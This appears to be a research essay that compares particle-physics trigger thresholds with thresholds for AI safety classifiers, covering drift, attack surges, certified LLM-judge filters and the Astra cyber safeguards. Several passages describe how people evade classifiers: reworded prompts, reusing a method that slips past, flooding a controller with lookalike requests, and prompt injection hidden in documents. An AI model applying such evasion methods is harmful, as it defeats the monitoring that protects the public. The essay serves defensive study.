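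Tag-and-probe has the same weakness here that ATLAS has to check for with its back-to-back muons, and it is probably much worse. Someone who disguises one request well will probably disguise the next one well too. Suppose 100 users each make two dangerous requests. The classifier has a 90% chance of flagging each request from 80 of them, but only a 5% chance for the other 20, who are more careful. Its true efficiency is 73%, but tag-and-probe would give 89% because the careful users would almost never supply a tag.

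Tags from outside the classifier would reduce this bias because they wouldn't depend on the classifier having flagged anything. ATLAS can similarly test muon triggers on events that a missing-momentum trigger recorded. For example, the police might release a name, as they did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A developer could then run its classifiers on the full history of that person's account and have reviewers look for what the classifiers missed. Such accounts would be few and would over-represent people who went on to do something visible.

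## Should thresholds move when traffic changes or attackers adapt?

A threshold should move when harmless traffic changes, but it shouldn't rise automatically whenever flags become more frequent, because the extra flags may be real attacks. Collider physicists can let software adjust thresholds based on the trigger rate alone, because their signal is too rare to affect that rate.

### The self-driving trigger

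As the beams weaken during a fill, fewer collisions overlap in each crossing, so the total jet energy in a typical event falls. A fixed threshold on that energy then passes fewer background events and fewer wanted events, because overlapping collisions add energy to both. Late in the fill, the trigger rejects wanted events while part of its allowed rate goes unused.

Emami and colleagues let software move the threshold. After each batch of events, it compares the measured rate with a target of 100 kHz. If $e_n$ is the measured rate minus the target in batch $n$, the next threshold is

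$$t_{n+1} = t_n + K_p\,e_n + K_d\,(e_n - e_{n-1}).$$

The constant $K_p$ sets how strongly the threshold responds to the error, and $K_d$ sets how strongly it responds to a change in the error. For example, if $K_p$ were 0.2 GeV per kHz (an invented value), a rate 10 kHz below the target would lower the threshold by 2 GeV. Engineers often add a third term for the accumulated past error, but it made no significant difference here.

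In simulation, the moving threshold recorded up to about 70% more signal than a fixed one. On publicly released CMS data from a 16-hour run in 2016, the gain was up to 25%. The simulated run probably exaggerated the drift. Simulated events have no order in time, so the researchers sorted them roughly from most to least crowded, and the events covered a whole year's range of crowding.

Both gains are relative to a fixed threshold. ATLAS and CMS already change their prescales as the beams weaken, and CMS has also adjusted some thresholds, so the gains over current practice would be smaller.

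The controller also responds to random variation. At a pass rate of 1 in 400, a batch of 20,000 events contains about 50 that pass, and that number typically varies by about 7, so the measured rate can move by 14 kHz even when nothing has changed. A live trigger processes far more events, so random variation affects it less, but a content classifier could have this problem if its developer updated the threshold too often.

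*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a follow-up in which Ding and colleagues trained controllers by trial and error. On the same CMS run, their two best controllers kept the jet-energy trigger's rate within tolerance 95% and 99% of the time, against 43% for a standard feedback controller. In exchange, efficiency for one rare Higgs boson decay fell by about 2 percentage points.

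### Adding efficiency and compute to the target

When a trigger has two thresholds, many pairs give a rate of 100 kHz. To choose among them, Emami and colleagues minimise a cost that adds the rate error to the lost efficiency:

$$C = \frac{|R - 100|}{4} + \frac{1-\epsilon}{0.05},$$

where $R$ is the rate in kHz and $\epsilon$ is the efficiency for two simulated signals. The denominators are the same as in their formula with a reserved share for anomalies.

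Another version also counts compute:

$$C_{\text{compute}} = C + \frac{\max(J - 5.7,\ 0)}{0.5} + \frac{\max(A - 2.5,\ 0)}{0.5}.$$

Here $J$ is the average number of jets in an accepted event, a rough measure of how long the event takes to process. $A$ is the average computing load of the algorithms that run next, set at 4 units for events the anomaly detector accepts and 1 for the rest. The penalty starts when $A$ reaches 2.5, which happens when half the accepted events come from the anomaly detector.

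To minimise these costs, a simple controller tries threshold pairs close to the current one and averages the best choices from the last five batches. It performed nearly as well as an idealised controller that was given the next batch in advance.

A developer could use a similar formula, with the length of an exchange in place of the number of jets. The efficiency term would be harder to adapt because physicists calculate it from simulated decays, which follow the same physics every year, whereas test attacks go out of date.

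### How content traffic drifts

Content traffic also changes. *State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens of traffic from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The average length of a prompt and its answer rose from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025, mainly because of programming.

Longer prompts can raise or lower a flag rate. One probe from Kramár and colleagues flagged 82% of very long harmless prompts. If such prompts grew from none to 1% of harmless traffic, the probe's flag rate on that traffic would rise from 1.1% to 1.9%. Another probe flagged almost none of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 88% of the long attacks, compared with 10% of the short ones. Its flag rate would fall as prompts got longer, which could look like an improvement.

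The guarded model can change as well. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tests safety classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text. Shifting those numbers by 1% to 2% could reduce the classifiers' accuracy to 50–55%, close to guessing, while their average confidence stayed at 70–75%. Probes read similar internal numbers, so a developer should test a probe on labelled examples after every model update before reusing its old threshold.

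Published evidence of drift in live classifiers is thin, and most studies simulate it. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor on four classifiers and five kinds of change. The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the latest scores and a frozen reference sample. With a window of 100 scores, it detected 87% of the changes, on average about 40 exchanges after they began. But the reference traffic was harmless and the changed traffic was mostly harmful prompts, which is a much bigger change than a live service would normally see. On mixed production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

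A moving threshold helps with slow drift of this kind. If a new product doubled the number of harmless exchanges above the threshold, a fixed threshold would produce twice as many false alarms and catch no more harmful exchanges.

### When the extra flags are real

Physicists can adjust trigger thresholds based on the total rate because almost all of it is background. Emami and colleagues describe any rare signal in their real data as statistically negligible. Protons also don't change their behavior in response to a trigger.

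Neither condition holds for content screening. On the invented service with 10 million exchanges a day, 90 of the 5,000 exchanges flagged each day (1.8%) are dangerous. Suppose the number of dangerous exchanges rises from 100 to 2,000 one day while harmless traffic stays the same. A classifier that still catches 90% of the dangerous exchanges will flag about 6,710 exchanges, 27% of them dangerous. A controller that holds the total at 5,000 flags would then raise the threshold.

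The table covers that day at the loosest and tightest thresholds from the earlier example, which normally give 5,000 and 500 flags. The second row is interpolated between the earlier operating points.

| Policy on the day of the attacks | Flags | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose threshold, left alone | 6,710 | 1,800 | 200 | 4,910 |
| Controller holds flags at 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,690 | 310 | 3,310 |
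| Tight threshold, left alone | 1,640 | 1,200 | 800 | 440 |
| Controller holds flags at 500 | 500 | at most 500 | at least 1,500 | |

However good the classifier is, 500 flags can catch at most 500 of the 2,000 dangerous exchanges in the last row. On the day when screening matters most, efficiency therefore falls from 60% to at most 25%.

The developer should loosen the threshold. On an ordinary day, moving from the middle setting in the earlier example to the loosest one adds 291 false alarms per extra catch. With 20 times as many dangerous exchanges, it adds about 15. For a developer who would accept 149 false alarms to avoid one miss, the likelihood ratio required to flag an exchange falls from about 671 to about 34.

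People could also manipulate such a controller by sending many harmless requests that look dangerous. The controller would raise the threshold, making real attacks more likely to get through.

### Steering by harmless traffic

A developer can avoid this problem by holding constant the false-positive rate on a reference sample of harmless exchanges, instead of the total flag rate. A wave of attacks then doesn't change the threshold. A new product or language changes it only once the sample includes the new traffic.

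Radar engineers have used a related method since the 1960s. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, describes detectors that compare each echo with echoes from nearby distances. The simplest one reports a target when

$$Z_0 > \tau \sum_{j=1}^{N} Z_j,$$

where $Z_0$ is the strength of the echo under test and the $Z_j$ are its neighbours. For one standard model of background echoes, the false-alarm probability is $(1+\tau)^{-N}$, however strong the background is. With 32 neighbours and a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, $\tau$ is about 0.33, so an echo has to be about 11 times as strong as the average neighbour.

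The method works less well if the reference contains another target. If one of the 32 neighbours is 100 times as strong as the others, the threshold rises about fourfold and can hide a weaker target. Engineers reduce the problem by leaving out the cells closest to the one being tested, in case its own echo has spilled into them. They can also replace the sum with a ranked value, such as the second-largest neighbour, which a single strong echo hardly changes.

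Attacks can contaminate an AI developer's reference sample too. Even on the day with 2,000 dangerous exchanges, a random sample would be 99.98% harmless, but the threshold depends on the highest scores, and more than a quarter of the exchanges above it are dangerous. Reviewers can correct for this by checking only the exchanges above the threshold. In a random sample of 100,000 exchanges, about 67 would score above the loose threshold, and reading them would take under six hours. Removing the 18 or so dangerous ones would leave 49, which gives the correct false-positive rate of 0.049%.

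That count has an uncertainty of about 14%, so it would be sensible to combine several days of samples before moving the threshold. This is slow, but most changes in harmless traffic are slow too. The method still depends on reviewers recognising attacks, because any attack they label harmless will push the threshold up.

### Alarms and surge capacity

Physics experiments that look for signals which raise the rate are a better model here than a collider. *The Fermi Gamma-Ray Burst Monitor* (2009) describes a satellite instrument that looks for brief flashes of gamma rays. It compares the current count rate with an average over the previous 17 seconds, excluding the latest 4 so that the start of a flash doesn't raise the baseline. When at least two detectors exceed their threshold, the instrument sends out detailed data that it otherwise holds in a temporary buffer, so a jump in the rate makes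 it keep more data.

A developer could set a similar alarm on the number of flags. On the invented service, suppose the daily number normally varies by 10%, or 500 flags. A jump from 5,000 to 6,710 would be 3.4 times that variation. A rise from 100 to 300 dangerous exchanges would add only 180 flags and go unnoticed. At the tighter threshold, the same rise would increase flags from 500 to 620, which is 2.4 times the usual variation of 50. It therefore makes sense to count flags at several thresholds, much as the gamma-ray instrument can run up to 120 triggers, each with its own threshold.

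Comparing whole score distributions, as Leong's monitor does, would be much less sensitive to rare attacks. Adding 1,900 dangerous exchanges to 10 million shifts the cumulative distribution by at most about 0.02 percentage points, but the usual 5% test requires a gap of about 0.06 points, even with two full days of traffic.

After an alarm, someone has to find out whether attacks or harmless traffic caused it. A news story about a disease, for example, could prompt thousands of innocent biology questions. A reviewer can distinguish the two by reading 100 randomly chosen flags, which takes about eight hours. About 27 would be dangerous on the day of the attacks, compared with one or two if harmless traffic had caused the same jump. A developer could therefore let software lower the threshold within a set range, but require a person to check some flags before raising it.

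A flag count can't reveal attacks that the classifier misses because, as Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, those attacks count as passed traffic and leave the block rate unchanged. Their monitor uses probes on the classifier's internal state to estimate whether each verdict is wrong, then counts the doubtful ones. In simulations, it detected all ten attack campaigns, each using a category of harm left out of the probes' training. By the first alarm, though, the campaign typically made up 11.5% of traffic. Dangerous exchanges make up only 0.02% of traffic on the invented service's bad day, so the monitor might miss them.

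When the alarm sounds, Sandoval and Topcu's system retrains the probes on newly labelled examples and accepts the update only if the new probes also perform well on separate labelled data. With a limited number of labels, this repair succeeded in 79 of 100 simulated episodes. This is safer than adjusting the threshold directly from the flag rate, because the labels show what kind of traffic caused the alarm.

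A developer also needs somewhere to send the extra flags. The team at Super-Kamiokande, a neutrino detector in a huge tank of water under a Japanese mountain, prepared for a similar overload. *Development of a data overflow protection system for Super-Kamiokande* (Mori, Abe and colleagues, 2024) explains that a very nearby exploding star could produce more than ten million events in 10 seconds, and the electronics would overflow and lose data at random. The team added a module that keeps counting hits on the light sensors throughout the burst and another that prescales events when the rate gets too high, so physicists can still reconstruct how the burst developed.

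*Supernova Model Discrimination with Hyper-Kamiokande* (2020) describes a larger successor to Super-Kamiokande that can handle a bigger surge of data. When the event rate jumps, its computers stop their usual data reduction and save everything as fast as the network allows. The design has enough buffer space and bandwidth for a supernova about 650 light years away.

For the invented service, keeping the tight threshold on the bad day would mean 1,140 extra reviews. At five minutes each, these would take 95 hours, or about a day's work for 12 people. A developer could train staff from other teams to help. If there still weren't enough reviewers, those available could read the highest-scoring flags and a small random sample of the rest, to estimate how many dangerous exchanges remained unread. Automatic refusals don't need extra staff, so a shortage of reviewers is no reason to raise the threshold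 for refusing.

### Attackers who look for weak spots

The example assumed that the classifier still caught 90% of dangerous exchanges as they became more common. In practice, people who want a dangerous answer can try different ways of asking and repeat whichever works.

Suppose there are ten ways to ask for the same dangerous information. Classifier A catches 95% of attempts that use nine of them but only 40% that use the tenth. Classifier B catches 85% of attempts with all ten. If all ten are equally common, A looks better, with an average efficiency of 89.5%. Once attackers discover the tenth way and switch to it, A catches 40% and B still catches 85%. Because attackers choose which methods to use, a classifier's average efficiency tends to fall towards its efficiency on the method it catches least often.

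LHCb's preference for an even spread makes more sense here than it did for unrelated harms. Someone seeking a particular answer can easily change how they ask, whereas someone attempting fraud doesn't switch to biological weapons just because a classifier is weak on biology.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected did worst on a set of rewritten prompts. To produce them, the researchers first tried a system that revised each prompt repeatedly using feedback, but it was not significantly better than a single rewrite. They acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

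Catching more of these attacks can mean flagging many more ordinary prompts. Another of their probes missed only 4% of the rewritten prompts, but it flagged 1.9% of short ordinary prompts and 44% of very long ones. On the invented service, 1.9% would be about 190,000 flags a day. If a developer knows where a classifier is weak, such as in one language, lowering the threshold only there would flag far fewer ordinary prompts than lowering it everywhere.

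A classifier's efficiency on single attempts also doesn't show how often it stops someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of being caught, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one attempt through. At 99% efficiency, the chance is about 10%. Closing an account at its fifth flag would reduce these chances to 41% and 5%, unless the person opens another account.

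An attacker who finds a way past the classifier and keeps reusing it may trigger no further flags, so the developer can't rely on the flag rate to detect the attack. If those attempts score far below the threshold, lowering it slightly won't catch them. The developer would have to discover the method another way, perhaps through an audit or a red-team test, and retrain the classifier to recognise it.

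## Is a budget the right basis for deciding how much danger to let through?

A fixed budget is a reasonable basis for setting thresholds on moderate harms, but a poor one for the most serious. Physicists who follow the trigger rule start with a data rate, find the lowest threshold that fits it, and accept the misses that result. A developer who copied them could use every hour of review time, meet the refusal target exactly, and still let through help with a biological weapon, without anyone deciding that this was acceptable.

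### What each error costs, and who pays

Physicists can usually make up for lost collisions by running the experiment longer, because for most measurements one collision of a given kind can replace another. If a trigger catches 80% of the decays of a certain kind, the experiment needs 25% more time to collect as many as a perfect trigger would. If it can't run longer, the physicists still get their measurement, with a statistical uncertainty about 12% larger. Extra running time costs money, though, and it doesn't help if the trigger rejects an entire kind of decay.

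Dangerous outputs aren't interchangeable in this way. Many misses do no harm, because the user never acts on the answer or could have found it elsewhere. A few could do lasting damage that catching the next hundred dangerous outputs wouldn't undo.

False positives also have different consequences in the two systems. Later trigger stages and analysts can remove the dull collisions that a trigger keeps, but a wrongful refusal affects a person. According to OpenAI's developer guide, someone who wrongly loses access to its cyber-capable models has to wait seven days or ask support staff to restore access sooner. OpenAI also says that API users can't resume a conversation its monitor has stopped, and that it can't always give them a detailed explanation.

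Unlike physicists, who can't recover a rejected collision, AI developers may have logs of both the outputs they passed and the requests they wrongly refused. They can use these logs to find and correct some of their mistakes later, although they can't take back an answer that somebody has already read.

ATLAS can't read out more than 100,000 events a second without new electronics, whereas an AI company can raise its screening budget by buying more computing and hiring more reviewers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company added monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". If a developer's reviewers can read only 500 flags a day, that limit is usually a spending decision, although hiring people who can judge a virology question may take months.

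This difference matters more because of who is harmed by the errors. A physics collaboration pays for its own computers and loses its own measurements, so it has good reason to balance the two. An AI company pays for review, but other people may be harmed by content its reviewers never see. A budget that suits the company can therefore be much too small for everyone else.

### What a bigger budget buys

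Defenders of the trigger rule can reply that physicists choose some of their budgets too. LHCb could raise its usual limit of a million events a second with faster software or more processors in the second stage. Evans and colleagues therefore tune the thresholds for several limits, typically between 0.5 and 1.5 million events a second.

Raising the limit from 0.8 to 1.2 million increases average efficiency by around 30%. Most of the extra capacity goes to general selections that serve much of the physics programme. At the higher limit, LHCb would collect in 10 months roughly what would take 13 months at the lower one. The collaboration still works within a limit, but it can compare the price of 50% more processing capacity with the price of three more months of running.

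A developer could draw the same curve for human review. The table uses the earlier service, which has 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them dangerous. Each review takes five minutes, and a reviewer costs an assumed $50 an hour.

| Reviews a day | Caught | Missed | Review cost a year | Cost per extra catch |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 60 | 40 | $0.8 million | $35 |
| 1,500 | 78 | 22 | $2.3 million | $230 |
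| 5,000 | 90 | 10 | $7.6 million | $1,200 |

Tripling the reviews from 500 to 1,500 raises catches by 30%, about the gain LHCb gets from 50% more capacity. A company that stops at 500 saves $6.8 million a year compared with the largest budget but lets through about 11,000 additional dangerous outputs, which it could have caught for an average of $625 each.

The developer can draw most of this curve by paying for extra reviews for a few weeks and counting how many more dangerous outputs the reviewers find. It doesn't need to know how many dangerous outputs it misses in total. But the curve leaves out the burden on users of having reviewers read more harmless conversations.

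### Capping the misses first

A developer can also reverse the rule and start with the largest miss rate it will accept, $\alpha$:

$$\text{choose } t \text{ to minimise } f(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1-\epsilon(t) \le \alpha.$$

The developer chooses the highest threshold that still meets the cap, then buys the capacity that threshold requires. On the invented service, a cap of 22% means 1,500 flags a day and about 16 full-time reviewers, while a cap of 10% means 5,000 flags a day and about 52 reviewers.

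Physicists sometimes decide how sensitive an experiment must be before they specify its detectors. In *Light Dark Matter eXperiment (LDMX)*, Åkesson, Berlin and colleagues (2018) propose firing electrons at a thin target and looking for ones that lose most of their energy to invisible particles. If dark matter formed in the simplest way in the hot early universe, theory implies a minimum strength for its interactions with ordinary matter, which gives the experiment a target sensitivity. The physicists plan for about 400 trillion electrons in a first phase, then specify detectors fast enough for the beam and sensitive enough to reject rare background events that imitate the signal.

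Physicists can get their target from theory, but an AI developer has to choose $\alpha$. A percentage also may not express what matters. Suppose the developer wants at most one dangerous answer a year to get through. With 100 dangerous requests a day, the miss rate would have to be below 0.003%, far lower than the rates developers have reported on difficult attacks.

If no usable threshold meets the cap, the developer has to build a better classifier, restrict who can use the capability, or withhold it. The budget rule never requires any of these steps, because some threshold always fits the budget. That difference is the main reason to prefer a cap for the most serious harms.

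A cap on misses has the opposite weakness, since it puts no limit on false alarms. Even a useless classifier can meet any cap by flagging everything. It therefore makes sense to cap misses only for a few categories, such as biological weapons, and let the others share a budget. The developer would still need to check how many harmless requests the classifier blocks in the capped categories.

### Certifying a miss rate

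A developer that sets a cap also needs evidence that its filter meets the cap. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for filters that have no adjustable threshold. The filter is an ordinary language model with written instructions to answer "block" or "allow". The researchers generate many versions of the instructions and look for the one that allows the most harmless material while keeping the miss rate under the cap.

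They test each version on labelled attacks that they did not use in writing it. From the number of misses, they calculate an upper bound on the true miss rate, and they certify the version only if the bound is within the cap. The simpler of their two methods tests 20 versions, any of which might pass by luck, so it requires 99.5% confidence for each version to give 90% confidence in the whole procedure.

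This means that a version tested on fewer attacks must miss a smaller share of them to be certified. With the 903 attacks in the researchers' largest certification set, a version can miss at most about 67, or 7.4%, and still be certified for a 10% cap. With the 149 attacks in a smaller set, it can miss only 5, or 3.4%.

The second method rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results. It limits how much each result reveals about the protected test data, so that the rewriting can't simply fit that data. The table gives its results with GPT-5.4-mini filtering documents, some of which contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system.

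| Cap on misses | Attacks missed in the final test | Harmless documents blocked |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% |

Every certified version in the main experiments stayed within its cap on new test data. The simpler method failed to certify anything in 4 of 12 settings for this kind of attack, while the rewriting method succeeded in all 12. The researchers also repeated the process on 50 random splits of the documents, with caps of 20% and 30%. Of these 100 attempts, 99 produced filters that met their caps and one produced no certificate.

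At the tightest cap on the miss rate, the filter blocked more than a fifth of the harmless documents, which would be intolerable on most services. Yet a 10% miss rate is still very loose for the gravest harms. To show with 90% confidence that a single filter misses at most 0.1% of attacks, a developer would have to test it on about 2,300 attacks, and it would have to catch them all.

### Why a certificate doesn't cover new attacks

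The certificate assumes that future attacks are random draws from the same population as the test attacks and that the filter model stays the same. Suppose a filter misses 10% of the attacks in that population. If a tenth of next month's attacks use a new method that the filter misses 90% of the time, its overall miss rate will be 18%. If all attacks use the new method, the miss rate will be 90%, even though the certificate will still be correct for the old attacks.

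A larger sample of the old attacks wouldn't help. Google DeepMind's probe did well on prompts with known jailbreaks but badly on rewritten ones, and no amount of testing on the known jailbreaks would have revealed that. The 50 random divisions have the same limitation because they all used one collection of documents.

Jawad and colleagues acknowledge this and separately tested a more persistent attacker. They prepared up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks and counted an attack as successful if the filter allowed any variant. A version certified for a 10% cap let through at most 7% of the attacks. Filters using instructions that two other methods had tuned for average accuracy let through 80%. This is encouraging, but 7% is only two attacks out of 30, so the true rate could easily be above 10%. The researchers also used the same variants against every filter, whereas a real attacker could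 study one filter and adapt to it.

A certificate is therefore more useful for rejecting a filter than for approving one. A filter that can't meet its cap on known attacks isn't ready, but a filter that meets the cap still needs red-teaming and audits.

### The friction OpenAI accepted for Astra

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how the severity of a possible miss can move an operating point. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Its system card lists the catastrophes OpenAI planned against, including a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

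OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It said it expected the safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend". They might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The reason it gave was the model's greater capability, not a shortage of reviewers or a change in traffic. Every threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so when a miss could do more harm, it is justified to accept more false alarms to avoid it.

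This resembles the reverse rule, because OpenAI judged the harm first and then paid for more monitoring. But its announcement didn't include a maximum miss rate or an estimate of how much legitimate work it expected to interrupt, so outsiders can't tell how far the operating point moved.

The published tests give only a partial answer. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and, as Fortune (2026) points out, complied with the other 8.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The test left out the production classifiers and used prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so the results don't measure the miss rate on real traffic. Astra's training had also made it more robust, so some of the gain came from a better detector.

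In biology, OpenAI reports both kinds of error for the model alone. The score for handling severe requests safely rose from 0.943 for Sol to 0.998 for Astra, while the score for not refusing benign requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. If these scores are roughly the shares of requests handled correctly, unsafe answers to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, and refusals of benign requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. Many people would accept that trade, though people whose benign requests are refused might not.

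There is a good argument for starting with a strict threshold. Users complain about wrongful refusals, so the developer soon learns where it has gone too far and can loosen the threshold. If it starts loose, it may learn about a miss only after an attack.

But a refusal can also lead to an attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that there is a "defender's window", a limited time to give defenders advanced AI before its offensive abilities become widely available. A defender whose work stops for a week may leave a flaw open for a week longer. Suppose one in every 1,000 interruptions to defenders' work leads to a breach as bad as the one the safeguard is meant to prevent. Accepting more than 1,000 interruptions to avoid one miss would then do more harm than good. Nobody seems to know the real rate, but treating each interruption as a mere nuisance would underestimate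 the harm.

### Alternatives to moving the threshold

Vetted access lets a developer keep a strict threshold for the public while approved defenders do their work. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI added two access tiers, Blue and Red, in August 2026. Blue access lets Astra complete far more security work, but in OpenAI's tests Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a set of arbitrary cyber requests.

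In November, OpenAI went further with a specialised model for security researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. A separate model lets the company loosen limits for specialists without changing the general threshold.

Vetting takes staff time too, but one check covers many requests. A researcher who asked 100 benign security questions a month would trigger about seven false flags at the selected Google DeepMind probe's error rate for such questions, and reviewing them would take a little over half an hour. After about four months, a two-hour check that removed the need for those reviews would have saved as much staff time as it took.

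The burden falls on defenders who are still waiting or can't qualify. When Astra launched, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with Blue access to follow. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits on its *Daybreak* page, which helps with the price but not with approval. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may find it harder than a bank's security team to prove a legitimate need.

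A developer can also make each false alarm less disruptive. When users can review an action that Astra's monitor has flagged as unauthorised and then continue, a false alarm briefly interrupts the task instead of ending it, so the developer can accept more false alarms and set a lower threshold. This works because the user is a reasonable judge of what they wanted. It would be useless against deliberate misuse, where the person approving the action is the one the safeguard is supposed to stop.
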